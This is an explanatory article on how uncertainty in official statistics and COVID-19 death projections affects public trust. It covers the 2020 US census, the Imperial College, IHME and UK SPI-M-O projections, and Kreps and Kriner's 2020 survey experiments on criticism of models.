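# Model uncertainty and public trust in scientific and official numbers: COVID-19 forecasts and the noisy census

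## What makes a published number uncertain, and what trust in it means

Much depends on the numbers that government agencies and scientists publish, such as how many people live in a county, how many are out of work, and how many will need a hospital bed next month. Statisticians estimate nearly all of these from surveys, official records and models, so the true value may be higher or lower than the published one. Since 2020 that uncertainty has become a political issue. Governments and their critics fought over COVID-19 models. The US Census Bureau deliberately added random errors, or noise, to its 2020 counts to protect privacy, and then had to defend doing so. In 2025 the US president dismissed the head of the federal labor statistics agency after revisions to job figures, and in June 2026 an order banned deliberate noise from US census statistics. Over the same years researchers tested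 how public trust changes when a publisher states a number's uncertainty, when the publisher omits it, and when an opponent exploits it.

The figure in a headline is usually a *point estimate*, the publisher's single best guess. Some publishers add an *uncertainty range*, a lower and an upper figure that should have the true value between them with a stated probability, most often 95%. Strictly, the 95% describes how often the method would produce a range containing the truth if the survey were repeated many times. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of British unemployment, which fell by an estimated 119,000 in the year to early 2019, plus or minus 96,000, a range of 23,000 to 215,000. Agencies commonly print the point estimate alone, and *Communicating Uncertainty in Official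 Economic Statistics* (Manski, 2015) warns that readers may then assume it has no error or misjudge the size of the error.

### Four reasons why a number may be wrong

Published numbers are uncertain partly because the people who collect data miss some of what they set out to count. To check its 2020 census, the US Census Bureau ran a separate sample survey and matched the answers against the census records. According to the bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022), the national total was 0.24% too low, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. But the census missed a net 4.99% of Hispanic residents and counted 1.64% too many non-Hispanic white residents. These are net figures, in which people counted twice offset people missed. The net national shortfall was 782,000, but the bureau estimated 18.8 million omissions, some of which it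 had already made up for by adding records for people it knew or believed to be there.

A model's assumptions are another source of error, as in the bureau's second check on the census. Its demographers separately estimated the population from birth and death records, immigration figures and Medicare enrollment. Nobody knows exactly how many people immigrated, so they made low, middle and high estimates. The census count was 0.22% above the low estimate and 1.21% below the high one. In a country of 331 million, that is a gap of more than four and a half million people, and it comes from the demographers' assumptions, not from sampling error. Uncertainty that arises from a model's assumptions and structure is called *model uncertainty*, and most of the pandemic disputes were about it.

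Some numbers change because an agency publishes them before all its data have arrived. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis issues several estimates of national output for the same quarter as fuller data come in, and each published change is a *revision*. Manski calls this uncertainty transitory because it shrinks with time. Other uncertainty is permanent, and in a column for the economics site VoxEU, he attributes much of it in surveys to households that never answered and people who may have answered inaccurately.

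Noise differs from the other sources of uncertainty because the publisher has a better number and alters it. An agency can break its promise of confidentiality through the tables it publishes. If only one person over 80 lives on a block, a table of race by age reveals that person's race. One remedy is to add or subtract small random amounts before publication, as the Census Bureau did with the local counts of its 2020 census. A block with 23 residents might then appear with 21 or 26. Because the agency sets the scale of the random amounts, it knows far more about this error than about the error from people its enumerators missed.

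An uncertainty range seldom covers every source of uncertainty in a number. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, point out that statisticians can readily put a range on the chance variation in who is sampled for a survey, while unrepresentative samples and inaccurate answers are harder to quantify and may matter more. A printed 95% range is therefore often too narrow. A range also doesn't settle what the number measures. For example, who counts as unemployed depends on a convention that can change.

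### Forecasts and projections

Numbers about the future raise a further difficulty, because each may be a *forecast*, which is what the forecaster expects to happen, or a *projection*, which is what would happen if stated assumptions held. The U.S. Census Bureau, for instance, publishes projections of the country's population, sometimes several at once with different assumptions about births, deaths and migration.

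Suppose that modelers project 40,000 deaths in an epidemic if shops and schools stay open, and 10,000 if they close. The government closes them and 11,000 people die. This doesn't show that the projection of 40,000 was wrong, because the shops and schools did not stay open. Testing it would require estimating how many people would have died if they had. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* evaluates only forecasts because they can be compared with what happened, while projections are much harder to score fairly. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* describes how an alarming projection can lead a government to act, after which the epidemic leaves the projected path and the projection looks wrong because people heeded it.

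*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* distinguishes models of "what will happen" from models of "what would happen if", but acknowledges that there is no bright line between them. Forecasts also rest on assumptions. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) shows that giving each projection in a set a probability turns the set into a forecast. If the modelers above think closure is 75% likely, their expected toll is three quarters of 10,000 plus one quarter of 40,000, or 17,500. Many modelers decline to state such probabilities, which are guesses about politics as much as about disease. The distinction protects careful modelers from unfair blame, but it can also protect careless ones, because nobody can show that a projection was wrong if its conditions never came about.

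### Three things that go by the name of trust

Studies measure at least three attitudes that newspapers and some researchers treat as one when they write that the public "trusts" or "distrusts" a statistic. *Trust in the number* is how accurate or reliable people judge a particular figure to be. *Trust in the source* is how honest and competent they judge the body that published it. The third is *support for using the number in policy*. Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, measured this support separately from trust in science when they asked Americans about COVID-19 models.

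Trust in a number, trust in the researchers who produced it, and support for a policy based on it can change separately. In spring 2020, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues told people that about 17% of those aged 70 to 80 who catch COVID-19 need hospital care, and also gave some of them a range of 10% to 34% (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). A sensible reader of the range might trust the 17% less, think no worse of the researchers who had been open about it, and still support special protection for people in their seventies, because even 10% is a lot of people. The range matters more when a policy depends on the exact number. A hospital manager deciding how many beds to prepare for every thousand infections in that age group could need anywhere from 100 to 340, and has good reason to hesitate over preparing 170.

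National surveys of trust also need careful interpretation. In a 2023 survey for the UK Statistics Authority, 87% of respondents trusted Britain's Office for National Statistics, and 85%, as The Independent reported, trusted the statistics it produces. Among those who expressed distrust, the most common reason, chosen by 49%, was that politicians misrepresent the statistics. That is a complaint about politicians rather than the statistics or the people who produce them. Indirect signs of trust are even harder to interpret. *The Evolution and Interpretation of "Statistical Purposes"* (2026) takes the steep fall in response rates to US federal surveys as a sign that trust in official statistics may be declining, but people also refuse surveys because they are busy or do not answer calls from strangers.

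A fall in trust is often the right response. A wide range means that the point estimate carries less information, and Kerr and colleagues say the size of the uncertainty should affect how accurate people think a figure is. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher O'Neill gives the example of investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much and gave him their savings. She thinks people should aim for "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". The statistician Spiegelhalter, a co-author of the van der Bles papers, concludes that agencies should be trustworthy and let the public decide whether to trust them. Rodgers (2026), in *Trust and official statistics*, a review for the UK's statistics regulator, divides trustworthiness into quality, which includes candor about a figure's limits, and probity, which means that nobody has distorted the figures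 to suit a policy.

On this view, trust in the number would ideally fall as the range widens, while trust in the source stays the same or rises. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) found something like the first part of this pattern. Slight uncertainty did not clearly reduce trust in a map, but heavy uncertainty lowered it, especially trust in the map's accuracy. However, the maps showed uncertainty by blurring their symbols, so some of the drop may have occurred because the maps were hard to read.

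### How a survey experiment works

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from *survey experiments*. In a typical one, Kerr and colleagues recruited 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020 and randomly assigned each to read one of three versions of the hospital statement. The control group read the 17% with no mention of uncertainty. The second group read the same text with the range in brackets, and the third read a sentence saying that the percentage was somewhat uncertain instead of a range. All three groups then answered the same questions on scales from 1 to 7. The score for trust in the number combined three questions, on whether it was reliable, accurate and trustworthy. A separate question, about "the people responsible for producing this number", measured trust in the source.

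Random assignment to groups this large spreads Conservatives, nurses, worriers and people who distrust all officials about evenly, so the groups differ on average only in what they read. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the wording caused it. An ordinary poll cannot show this, because people who have seen uncertainty ranges in real life also differ in many other ways from people who have not.

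Researchers report the effect as a difference between groups. On a seven-point scale, a control average of 4.5 and a treated average of 4.2 give an effect of minus 0.3 scale points. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the 0.3 becomes 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small. When the question is whether people support or oppose something, the effect is given in percentage points. A drop in support from 60% to 50% is 10 percentage points, or a 17% fall in the number of supporters. *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), Cornell University's press release on the work of Kreps and Kriner, gives percentages without specifying whether they are percentage points or relative changes. With about 3,500 people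 in each group, a simple comparison can detect a difference of less than a tenth of a scale point, so a statistically significant effect may be too small to matter.

The method's limits come mostly from the setting. Participants in the study by Kerr and colleagues were paid members of online panels who answered immediately after reading one short paragraph. This design cannot show whether an effect lasts or how it changes when people see ranges repeatedly. It also measures opinions, and provides little evidence of whether people would act on them. The sample probably includes few people who distrust officials enough to refuse surveys. In the first experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, the figures came from an unnamed "official report" so that feelings about a particular agency would not affect the answers. This is good design, but the result may not carry over to an agency already under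 attack. A later experiment by the same team, with 1,531 readers on the BBC News website, had a more natural setting but still involved a single reading. Above all, the surveys leave out opponents, who in public life also read the range and quote it in their arguments.

### Two expectations about candor

Many scientists and policy makers tacitly assume that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust, according to a 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues. They fear that it will signal incompetence and encourage critics. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of that field, notes that experts hesitate to publish the uncertainty in a forecast because it invites criticism and the public may misread it. The worry has some basis. In earlier work by Johnson and Slovic, which van der Bles and colleagues cite, some people saw an agency's admission of uncertainty as a sign of honesty but still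 doubted its competence. Admitting uncertainty could reduce trust in two ways. Readers may think less of the publisher on their own, which a simple survey experiment can test. Politicians may also use the admission to attack the publisher, and testing that requires including such an attack in the experiment.

Others expect that hiding uncertainty will damage trust more later. O'Neill is often cited for the view that transparency can build trust in authorities. If an agency publishes growth of 2.0% with no range and then revises it to 1.6%, the change looks like a blunder or a trick. If the agency had first published a range of 1.2% to 2.8%, the revision would fall inside it and need less explanation. Van der Bles and colleagues give the example of the British government's September 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons. The Butler Review concluded in 2004 that the dossier had dropped or blurred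 expressions of uncertainty present in the secret assessments. Van der Bles and colleagues use the case to show the effect on the decision to go to war and do not measure trust, but it also shows how hidden doubts come out when published claims turn out to be wrong.

Both expectations could be correct. Disclosing uncertainty might lower trust in the number today, while hiding it lowers trust in the source if the number later proves wrong. An agency would then have to weigh a small, certain loss of trust against a larger, possible one. That choice depends heavily on how likely the number is to be wrong. It also depends on the quality of the range, since a publisher whose range turns out too narrow will look wrong despite having disclosed the uncertainty. An experiment that ends when the participant finishes reading can measure only the immediate loss. To measure the later one, researchers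 have to ask again after the number has proved wrong.

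## Pandemic projections that were fought over: Imperial College, IHME and the UK's "4,000 deaths a day" chart

In 2020, several published numbers turned out to be wrong, or appeared to, within weeks. The longest arguments were over projections of COVID-19 deaths from Imperial College London, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle, and from the academic groups that advised the British government that autumn. The modelers all attached conditions to their figures, but the conditions were usually reported less widely than the figures.

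### Half a million deaths if nobody did anything

On 16 March 2020 a team led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson at Imperial College published a report on what the new virus could do to Britain and the United States. The team used a computer simulation of individual people who live in households, go to school or work, and infect one another. It assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others on average, a number called R, and that the virus would kill about 0.9% of those infected. If governments took no measures and people did not change their behavior, the simulation projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. When the team varied R from 2.0 to 2.6, the British figure ranged from 410,000 to 550,000.

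The team called the no-action case unlikely and focused on cases in which governments acted. In the model, isolating the sick, quarantining their households and shielding the elderly would roughly halve deaths but still overwhelm hospitals. Distancing for everyone and school closures, switched on and off until a vaccine arrived, would reduce the two-year total for Great Britain to between fewer than 10,000 and almost 50,000 deaths. The choice of policy could therefore change the toll tenfold or more, a much larger effect than uncertainty about R, which changed the no-action toll by about a third.

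Politicians and newspapers mostly repeated the half million, often without saying that it assumed no control measures. Ministers already knew of a similar figure, because their advisers had been planning since early March around a worst case of about 520,000 deaths. Britain locked down on 23 March. Two days later Ferguson told members of Parliament that with the lockdown in place deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. Critics said he had cut his estimate by 96%, but they were wrong, because the two figures rested on different assumptions. The lower figure does deserve criticism, because the lockdown it assumed took place and the official British toll still reached 41,650 by 1 September.

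The most thorough critique of the report's science came from Cooper, Dimitriou and Arandjelovíc (2021), in *How Good is the Science That Informs Government Policy*. They object that the team based its estimate of R on the first 425 recorded cases in Wuhan, a city with different weather, households and habits, when European data already existed. They also argue that people who catch a virus early are the most exposed to it, so an R measured among them is too high for everyone else, and an epidemic would peak sooner than the simulation implied. Finally, they say the team varied too few of its assumptions to learn which ones mattered.

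These objections differ in strength. Modelers who later reconstructed the English epidemic concluded that R had almost certainly been above 2.4 before the lockdown, so the Wuhan figure was, if anything, too low. The point about uneven exposure is stronger, because uneven exposure does reduce the number of deaths expected without any action, though Cooper and colleagues do not estimate by how much. Their complaint about untested assumptions has held up best. Wouter Edeling, Peter Coveney and colleagues later varied the inputs of the Imperial code systematically. They reported in 2021 that 19 of its 940 parameters had the most influence on the results, and that uncertainty in those inputs could grow by up to 300% in the output.

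Cooper and colleagues also point to Sweden, which never locked down and had recorded 4,350 deaths by the end of May. That does not test the no-action case, because the Swedish government recommended distancing and many people complied. A Swedish model gives a fairer test. Thorén and Gerlee (2024), in *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface*, describe a simulation by Kamerlin and colleagues that was similar to Imperial's. In early April 2020, it projected that Sweden would have 90,000 deaths by 1 June if it kept its existing measures. Sweden made no major changes, and about 6,000 people died. The projection was fifteen times too high, and a change in policy cannot explain the error. This is a good reason to distrust the precision of Ferguson's figure of 510,000, though it does not prove that his figure was wrong by as much.

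### IHME's sixty thousand

On 29 March 2020 Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response to the epidemic, cited a new model from IHME at a press briefing. It soon became one of the most quoted in the country. Ferguson's team had simulated infections, but IHME fitted a curve to the epidemic in places that the virus had reached earlier, especially China and Italy, and estimated how far along that curve each American state was. The method was quick and needed few assumptions about the virus itself. But the earlier places had locked down, so using their curve built the effects of lockdown into the projections.

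IHME assumed "full social distancing", meaning strict stay-at-home orders, closed schools and non-essential businesses, and severe limits on travel. It also assumed that every state without these measures would adopt them within seven days and keep them until 30 May. On that basis, its projection for American deaths in the first wave was about 81,000 in late March, 94,000 at the start of April and 60,000 on 8 April. It rose to 74,000 near the end of the month and to 134,000 on 4 May, after a major revision of the model and with states already reopening. The 60,000 projection had a range of roughly 31,000 to 127,000, which few people repeated. On 20 April President Trump said that the country was heading for 50,000 or 60,000 deaths. The toll was 107,000 at the end of May and passed 127,000 around the start of July, although IHME's range was for deaths up to early August.

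The total is a poor test of the model because it depends so much on what the states did. Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) used a better test in *Learning as We Go*, comparing IHME's predictions of the next day's deaths in each state with the actual numbers. Between 30 March and 2 April, the actual number fell outside the 95% range in 51% to 76% of states, depending on the day, instead of the expected 5%. The misses also changed direction. On Monday 30 March deaths were below the range in 47% of places, and on Tuesday they were above it in 51%. Offices often report few deaths after a weekend and catch up later, which may explain some of this, but a forecaster of reported deaths has to allow for these delays.

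After IHME revised the model in April, 74% to 100% of states had death counts inside the next-day range. Marchant and colleagues attribute most of this improvement to wider ranges, since the point estimates were no more accurate than before. In early May IHME narrowed the ranges again, and the share of states inside dropped to 45%. A wide enough range is nearly always right, but it is of little use to a governor. The April ranges for New York were between 300 and 2,000 daily deaths wide, according to *A Case Study in Model Failure* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020).

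Bad projections may also have done harm in New York. IHME's projections from 25 to 31 March of intensive-care beds in use on 1 April were all far too high, and the true figure fell outside their ranges even though these were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide. By late April the model was too low, projecting no beds in use by mid-May. Expecting hospitals to overflow, the state sent more than 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes under a directive of 25 March, and over 5,800 people died in New York nursing homes. Chin and colleagues call this a major mistake, but they do not show that IHME's figures caused it, and the state issued the directive on the day IHME began its forecasts.

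Chin and colleagues found that three other models did little better on daily deaths. Across all four, only 10.2% of predictions came within 10% of the death counts the modelers had used. Newspapers and universities published conflicting daily counts for the same state, and a correction left one series with a negative number of deaths for 19 April. Only the Los Alamos National Laboratory model had 95% ranges that contained close to 95% of the reported counts, and its first forecast appeared on 16 April, after the big decisions had been made. Governor Andrew Cuomo said on 24 March that he operated "on numbers and on projections", but on 25 May he said of the national experts, "They were all wrong."

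### Was the sixty thousand a forecast?

In *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, Schroeder (2021) argues that most of this scorn was misplaced. Schroeder, a philosopher who has co-written work with IHME's director, Christopher Murray, says the early April figure was a projection that almost everyone misread as a forecast. The heading on IHME's website was "Covid-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020". In its paper, IHME estimated how many people would die "assuming social distancing measures are maintained" and warned that the results would not hold if states failed to enforce them. IHME also gave no argument that all the states would comply, which it would have needed for a forecast.

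If Schroeder is right, the 107,000 deaths do not refute IHME's projection of 60,000, because that projection assumed the whole country would do everything it could, which did not happen. The public heard only that about 60,000 people would die, so it missed how bad the news was. The figure also could not help anybody decide whether to relax the measures, since IHME had projected only one course of action. Schroeder calculates that, if the model was accurate, the failure to lock down fully led to about 47,000 additional deaths by the end of May. A comparison with Germany makes the 60,000 at least plausible. Germany has about a quarter as many people as the United States, acted aggressively, and had 9,000 deaths in its first wave.

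The evidence that IHME meant its figure as a forecast comes mostly from IHME itself. Murray told critics "We were willing to make a forecast", and he was surprised that most states had not adopted the measures. IHME's published FAQ used the word "forecasting" and gave the purpose as helping hospitals prepare. Schroeder admits all this, and also that a hospital manager buying ventilators needs a forecast. But he argues that once governors had plainly refused to lock down, readers should have treated the figure as conditional, whatever its makers believed.

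That is good advice to readers, but it doesn't clear IHME. If Murray expected the states to comply, then he expected 60,000 deaths, and he was wrong about the states. The defense also doesn't explain the next-day misses. People who die tomorrow caught the virus weeks ago, so closing schools next week can't change tomorrow's deaths. Those misses were failures of the model under either reading, and they also weaken the 47,000, which depends on the same model.

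Politicians had their own reasons to read the figure of 60,000 deaths as a forecast rather than a projection. As a forecast, it was reassuring and seemed to show that the policy was working, whereas as a projection it was a standard that the country was failing to meet. The White House cited the model when it recommended a short extension of distancing guidelines that were far looser than the ones IHME had assumed, which Schroeder calls a misuse.

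### Doubts that a model leaves out

IHME printed its main condition at the top of the page, but Thorén and Gerlee focus on the conditions that modelers leave unstated. They argue that modelers "domesticate" uncertainty. Faced with more unknowns than anyone could handle, a modeler makes some of them manageable by including them in the model and leaves out the rest. The published range then covers only the unknowns in the model.

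Thorén and Gerlee use a simple example to explain how this affects the width of a range. Fitting a straight line to data means estimating two quantities, the height and the slope, and fitting a curve that can also bend adds a third. With the same data and an equally close fit, the ranges around the line will be narrower because fewer quantities are easier to estimate. The narrow range would be justified if the truth were a straight line, but an epidemic is more complicated than either shape, so the narrowness comes from the modeler's choice of a simple curve. They say this applies to IHME's model, among others, and its first ranges missed the outcomes in most states. They also reproduce forecasts from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects predictions from many American teams. Although the teams had the same data, their ranges differ widely.

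Modelers also leave things out because they cannot predict them. In November 2020 a new variant appeared in England that spread about 30% more easily than the original virus. No modeler could have known when such a variant would come or what it would do, and most left variants out. By contrast, Kamerlin and colleagues drew on demography, sociology, hospital logistics and other fields, but Thorén and Gerlee think each addition brought in more quantities that were poorly known, until the model was less reliable than a simpler one.

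Thorén and Gerlee conclude that printing a range is neither sufficient nor necessary for good advice, which depends on whether the modeler has kept in the doubts that bear on the decision. They recommend that modelers and officials work together from the start. Their argument is persuasive for officials, but the public has no part in that cooperation, and outsiders cannot find out what the modelers left out unless the assumptions are published. Thorén and Gerlee leave out a condition themselves when they write that the Imperial and IHME models both "wildly exaggerated" outcomes such as daily deaths and hospital admissions. IHME did overstate New York's need for beds, but its April death total was too low, and Imperial's toll assumed no action, so no one could have observed it.

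### Four thousand a day

The British chart began as a planning exercise. SPI-M-O, the committee of academic modelers that advised the government, reported in its *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2020) that infections and hospital admissions in England had exceeded the "reasonable worst case" by mid-October 2020. This was the government's official scenario for how bad the winter might plausibly get, and it had assumed that ministers would halt the rise in mid-September. They had not, so the modelers began making a new one.

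Four groups ran their models between 9 and 19 October. SPI-M-O's *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020) lists their assumptions: an R of 1.3 to 1.5, about 10% more transmission in winter, permanent immunity after infection, and no measures beyond those of early October. The models therefore left out the local restrictions, or "tiers", that began on 14 October. The curve from the University of Cambridge and Public Health England peaked at more than 4,000 deaths a day in England, and the other three peaked at roughly half that or less. SPI-M-O interpreted the four together as showing a large epidemic of about 2,000 deaths a day, peaking in December, and warned that beyond six weeks its models were "quantitatively very uncertain".

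On 31 October Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, showed all four curves on television. In the published *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference* (2020), the chart is labelled in capitals as showing scenarios, not predictions or forecasts. Viewers were not told the assumptions, the figure of 2,000 or why one curve was so much higher than the rest. Boris Johnson then announced a second lockdown, saying in his *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) that "no responsible PM can ignore the message of those figures", and newspapers reported the highest number.

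Within days, critics noticed that the top curve was already wrong. It implied about 1,000 deaths a day by the beginning of November, but the latest daily count was under 140. Goodenough reported in The Spectator (*Vallance and Whitty hit back over 'scary' lockdown graph criticism*) that the Oxford academic Carl Heneghan called the chart "now proven to be incorrect". Ferguson replied in the Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown* that the figures came from preliminary work on a scenario meant to be pessimistic.

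MPs questioned Vallance and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, on 3 November, the day before the Commons voted on the lockdown. *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020), the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's transcript of the session, records how both sides saw the chart. Graham Stringer, a Labour member, told Vallance that people would remember 4,000 deaths a day whatever caveats came with it. Vallance answered that he had presented it as an older scenario, less reliable than the six-week projections, and that "if it did not come across, I regret that". Andrew Griffith, a Conservative, asked him to discard the outlying curve. Vallance refused to call it discredited, but he accepted that two of the four curves had started above the real data and said that "data trumps models". Jeremy Hunt, a former health secretary,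 pointed out that projected deaths on one slide were two to four times the spring peak, while hospital admissions on the next were only about 25% above it.

Whitty argued that the case for acting did not depend on the chart. He cited 536 COVID-19 patients in English hospitals on 7 September and more than 10,000 on 3 November, a doubling about every two weeks. The danger of that growth is clear without a model. His argument is convincing, but it makes the choice of slide harder to understand, because the officials had a strong argument from plain counts and still presented a weak one that their opponents could attack.

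Officials did have to correct two other slides, which showed the six-week projections that Vallance had recommended as the reliable ones. These projections came from SPI-M-O's *Medium-Term Projections and Scenarios* (2020), which extended current trends on the assumption of no new measures. Officials found an error in the ranges and reissued both slides. According to City AM's *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown*, the upper figure fell from 1,500 deaths a day, well above the spring peak, to just under 1,000, about level with it. According to a note on the new slides, the change does not affect the insights from the analysis. But much of the members' debate was about whether this wave would be worse than the last one.

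On 5 November the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics regulator, published *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic*. It noted that the sources for the slides had appeared three days after the slides, and that Johnson had cited the reasonable worst case although the government had not published its data and assumptions. It held that anyone who publicly refers to a model to justify a major decision should publish the outputs, methods and main assumptions at the same time. Humpherson (2020), the head of the regulator, wrote to Vallance that the late release of such information had "potential to confuse the public and undermine confidence in the statistics". The regulator gave no opinion on whether any projection was right, although Osborne (2020), in *Sir Patrick Vallance publicly warned over use of 'reasonable worst-case scenario'*, and other journalists treated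 its criticism as a verdict on the 4,000 figure.

In *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19*, Vallance agreed that timely publication mattered and pointed to more than 400 documents that the advisers had already released. He said his office did not own the data and could not always publish them quickly. When Lord Lilley raised the reissued charts in the House of Lords on 9 November, the health minister accepted the regulator's criticism in full, according to Hansard (2020), the official record. The modelers, the ministers and the regulator all agreed on the principle, but nobody had been clearly responsible for following it.

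England locked down on 5 November, so the condition for the four curves never held. Deaths in the United Kingdom nonetheless rose to more than 1,200 a day in January 2021, after the new variant had spread, which bore out Whitty's statement to the committee that a return to the April peak was "entirely realistic". In September, Vallance and Whitty had warned of 200 deaths a day by mid-November, and many people accused them of scaremongering. There were 1,397 deaths in the last week of October, or about 200 a day, as the microbiologist Simon Clarke remarked in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the ONS release on deaths registered* (2020). Few people corrected the accusation, although the 4,000 figure is still famous.

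### What evaluators concluded later

In 2022 Estee Cramer and colleagues scored the death forecasts that American teams had sent to the Forecast Hub, and their results supported SPI-M-O's warning about projecting far ahead. The error twenty weeks ahead was three to five times as large as the error one week ahead. A combination of all the teams' forecasts was more consistently accurate than any single team's, which supports Vallance's preference for SPI-M-O's combined projection and counts against showing four separate curves on television.

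The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's November 2025 report on the government's decisions found that a lack of clear objectives from ministers had hampered scientific advisers. This is close to Thorén and Gerlee's complaint that modelers and officials were working on different problems. The report also concluded that locking down a week earlier, on 16 March 2020, would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave by about 23,000. That figure, too, is a model's projection, and newspapers paid about as much attention to its assumptions as they had to those behind the half-million figure.

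### Did trust in scientists fall?

Americans' trust in scientists fell after the pandemic began, but most of the fall came after the 2020 arguments over the IHME and Imperial projections. In April 2020, 87% of Americans told the Pew Research Center they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest. In November 2020, 84% still did. The share then fell to 73% in October 2023 and recovered slightly to 76% a year later. Most of the fall was among Republicans, who went from 85% to 61% and then to 66%, while Democrats went from 91% to 86% and then to 88%. If people had lost trust mainly because projections seemed to fail, one would expect an earlier fall, in 2020 and 2021, and a smaller gap between the parties.

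In Britain, by contrast, more people said they had gained trust in scientists than lost it. *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased* (Radrizzani, Fonseca and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 2,035 adults in June 2021, some seven months after the 4,000 chart. A third said they trusted scientists more than at the start of the pandemic, 7% said less and 60% saw no change. When asked about geologists as a check, 90% reported no change, so people were not simply answering every question positively. Those who had distrusted scientists before the pandemic were more likely to say they now trusted them even less. People may have misremembered how much they trusted scientists earlier. But surveys from before the vaccines had found no rise in Britain, which suggests that the vaccines caused the increase.

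*Trust in scientific institutions and experts* (Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen, 2024) draws on five Finnish surveys that repeated the same questions between April 2020 and March 2022, with 5,448 responses in all. Trust in science stayed high, and opinion of the national health institute improved, even though critics had accused it of underestimating the epidemic at the start. Trust in the ministry fell early and then recovered. The one lasting decline was in the share who agreed that university researchers were the most reliable experts in "predicting and managing" the pandemic. That question is the closest any of these surveys came to asking about modelers. Because it asked who was most reliable, the share may have fallen only because more people came to favor the health institute. Finland also had few deaths by European standards, and no major party there opposed vaccination.

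None of these surveys can isolate the effect of a failed projection. Respondents also lived through lockdowns, changing advice on masks, a successful vaccine and years of partisan argument, and there is no comparable group that experienced all this without hearing of the models. The surveys also ask about "scientists", a word that brings to mind vaccine makers and doctors at least as readily as modellers. Isolating the models' effect takes a survey experiment, and Kreps and Kriner ran five on COVID-19 models in 2020.

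## Kreps and Kriner's five experiments on COVID-19 models, 2020

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, surveyed more than 6,000 American adults online in May and June 2020, while states were deciding when to reopen. Respondents read short texts about COVID-19 models, then gave their opinions on science in general and on whether officials should use the models to guide decisions such as reopening.

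According to Medical News Today's *Difficulties in communicating COVID-19 science made clear in new study*, two of the five experiments tested the effect of who was criticizing or defending the models, one tested what happens when new findings force a reversal, and two compared alarming, hostile and measured ways of talking about uncertainty. The 6,000 participants averaged about 1,200 per experiment, and each experiment divided its participants into groups, which limits how small an effect it could detect.

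### Governors, then Cuomo and Cornyn

One experiment varied only the party and stance of some unnamed governors. Some respondents read that "some Democratic Governors have questioned the accuracy" of the models, and others read the same about Republican governors. Other groups read that Democratic or Republican governors supported the science. The two sentences about critics differed only in the party label, so a difference between those two groups' answers must come from that label.

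Dolan (2020) reported in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models*, an article for the news site PsyPost, that people who read about Democratic criticism of the models became less supportive of science. Republican criticism had little effect on the average respondent, but it raised Democrats' support for science and for using the models. Republican governors' defenses of the science, which went against their party's general position, also had little effect.

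A second experiment used quotations from real politicians instead of unnamed governors. Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, had relied on projections in March and dismissed them in May. John Cornyn, a Republican senator from Texas, had asked on Twitter in April for a discussion of the "uses and abuses" of modeling once the crisis was over. After a quotation from Cuomo, support for using models to guide reopening fell by 13%. Support for science in general also fell, though the press accounts don't give the figure. Cornyn's words, like those of the unnamed Republicans, made little difference.

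The experiment with real quotations is more realistic but a weaker test of the effect of party. Cuomo was on national television every day that spring, ran the state with the most deaths, and had used the models himself. Cornyn was a senator with no epidemic to manage. Respondents may have listened to Cuomo because he was famous, because he had experience with the models, or because his words were blunter. The experiment with unnamed governors is a better test of party, and its results are consistent with those from the real quotations, which supports Kreps and Kriner's interpretation.

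The 13% drop that the press repeated comes from the university's release, *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science*. It is a drop in support for using the models in policy, not in trust in the models or in scientists. The release doesn't specify whether the drop is in percentage points or relative to the starting level, so support that started at 60% could have ended at 47% or at about 52%.

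The choice also affects how certain the result is. If 1,200 people were split equally into groups that read Cuomo, Cornyn or neither, each group would have 400 members. Chance alone would often produce a gap of several points between two groups that size, and only gaps above about 7 points would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. A fall from 60% to 47% would be well above that threshold, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 20 points, while a fall from 60% to 52% would be just above it. For the same reason, a finding of "little effect" from Republican criticism rules out only a large effect, since a fall of 4 or 5 points could have gone undetected. And if Cuomo lowered support by 8 points and Cornyn by 3, the difference between their effects would not be significant, even though only Cuomo's effect would be significant on its own.

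HealthExec's *Acknowledgement of uncertainty a must in COVID communication*, a trade-press summary, gives the same 13% but misidentifies Cuomo, a Democrat, as a Republican. This error reverses the finding, because the study's main result depends on the critic's party.

### Why unexpected criticism might persuade

Political scientists call a signal of where a party or politician stands a *party cue*. Kreps and Kriner propose that cues influence people more when they are unexpected, whereas the usual account is that people follow cues from their own party and resist those from the other. Kriner told Dolan that Republican criticism of science "is baked into most people's expectations", so people learn nothing from hearing it again. A Democrat who criticizes the models is going against the party's reputation, and people infer that there must be a good reason.

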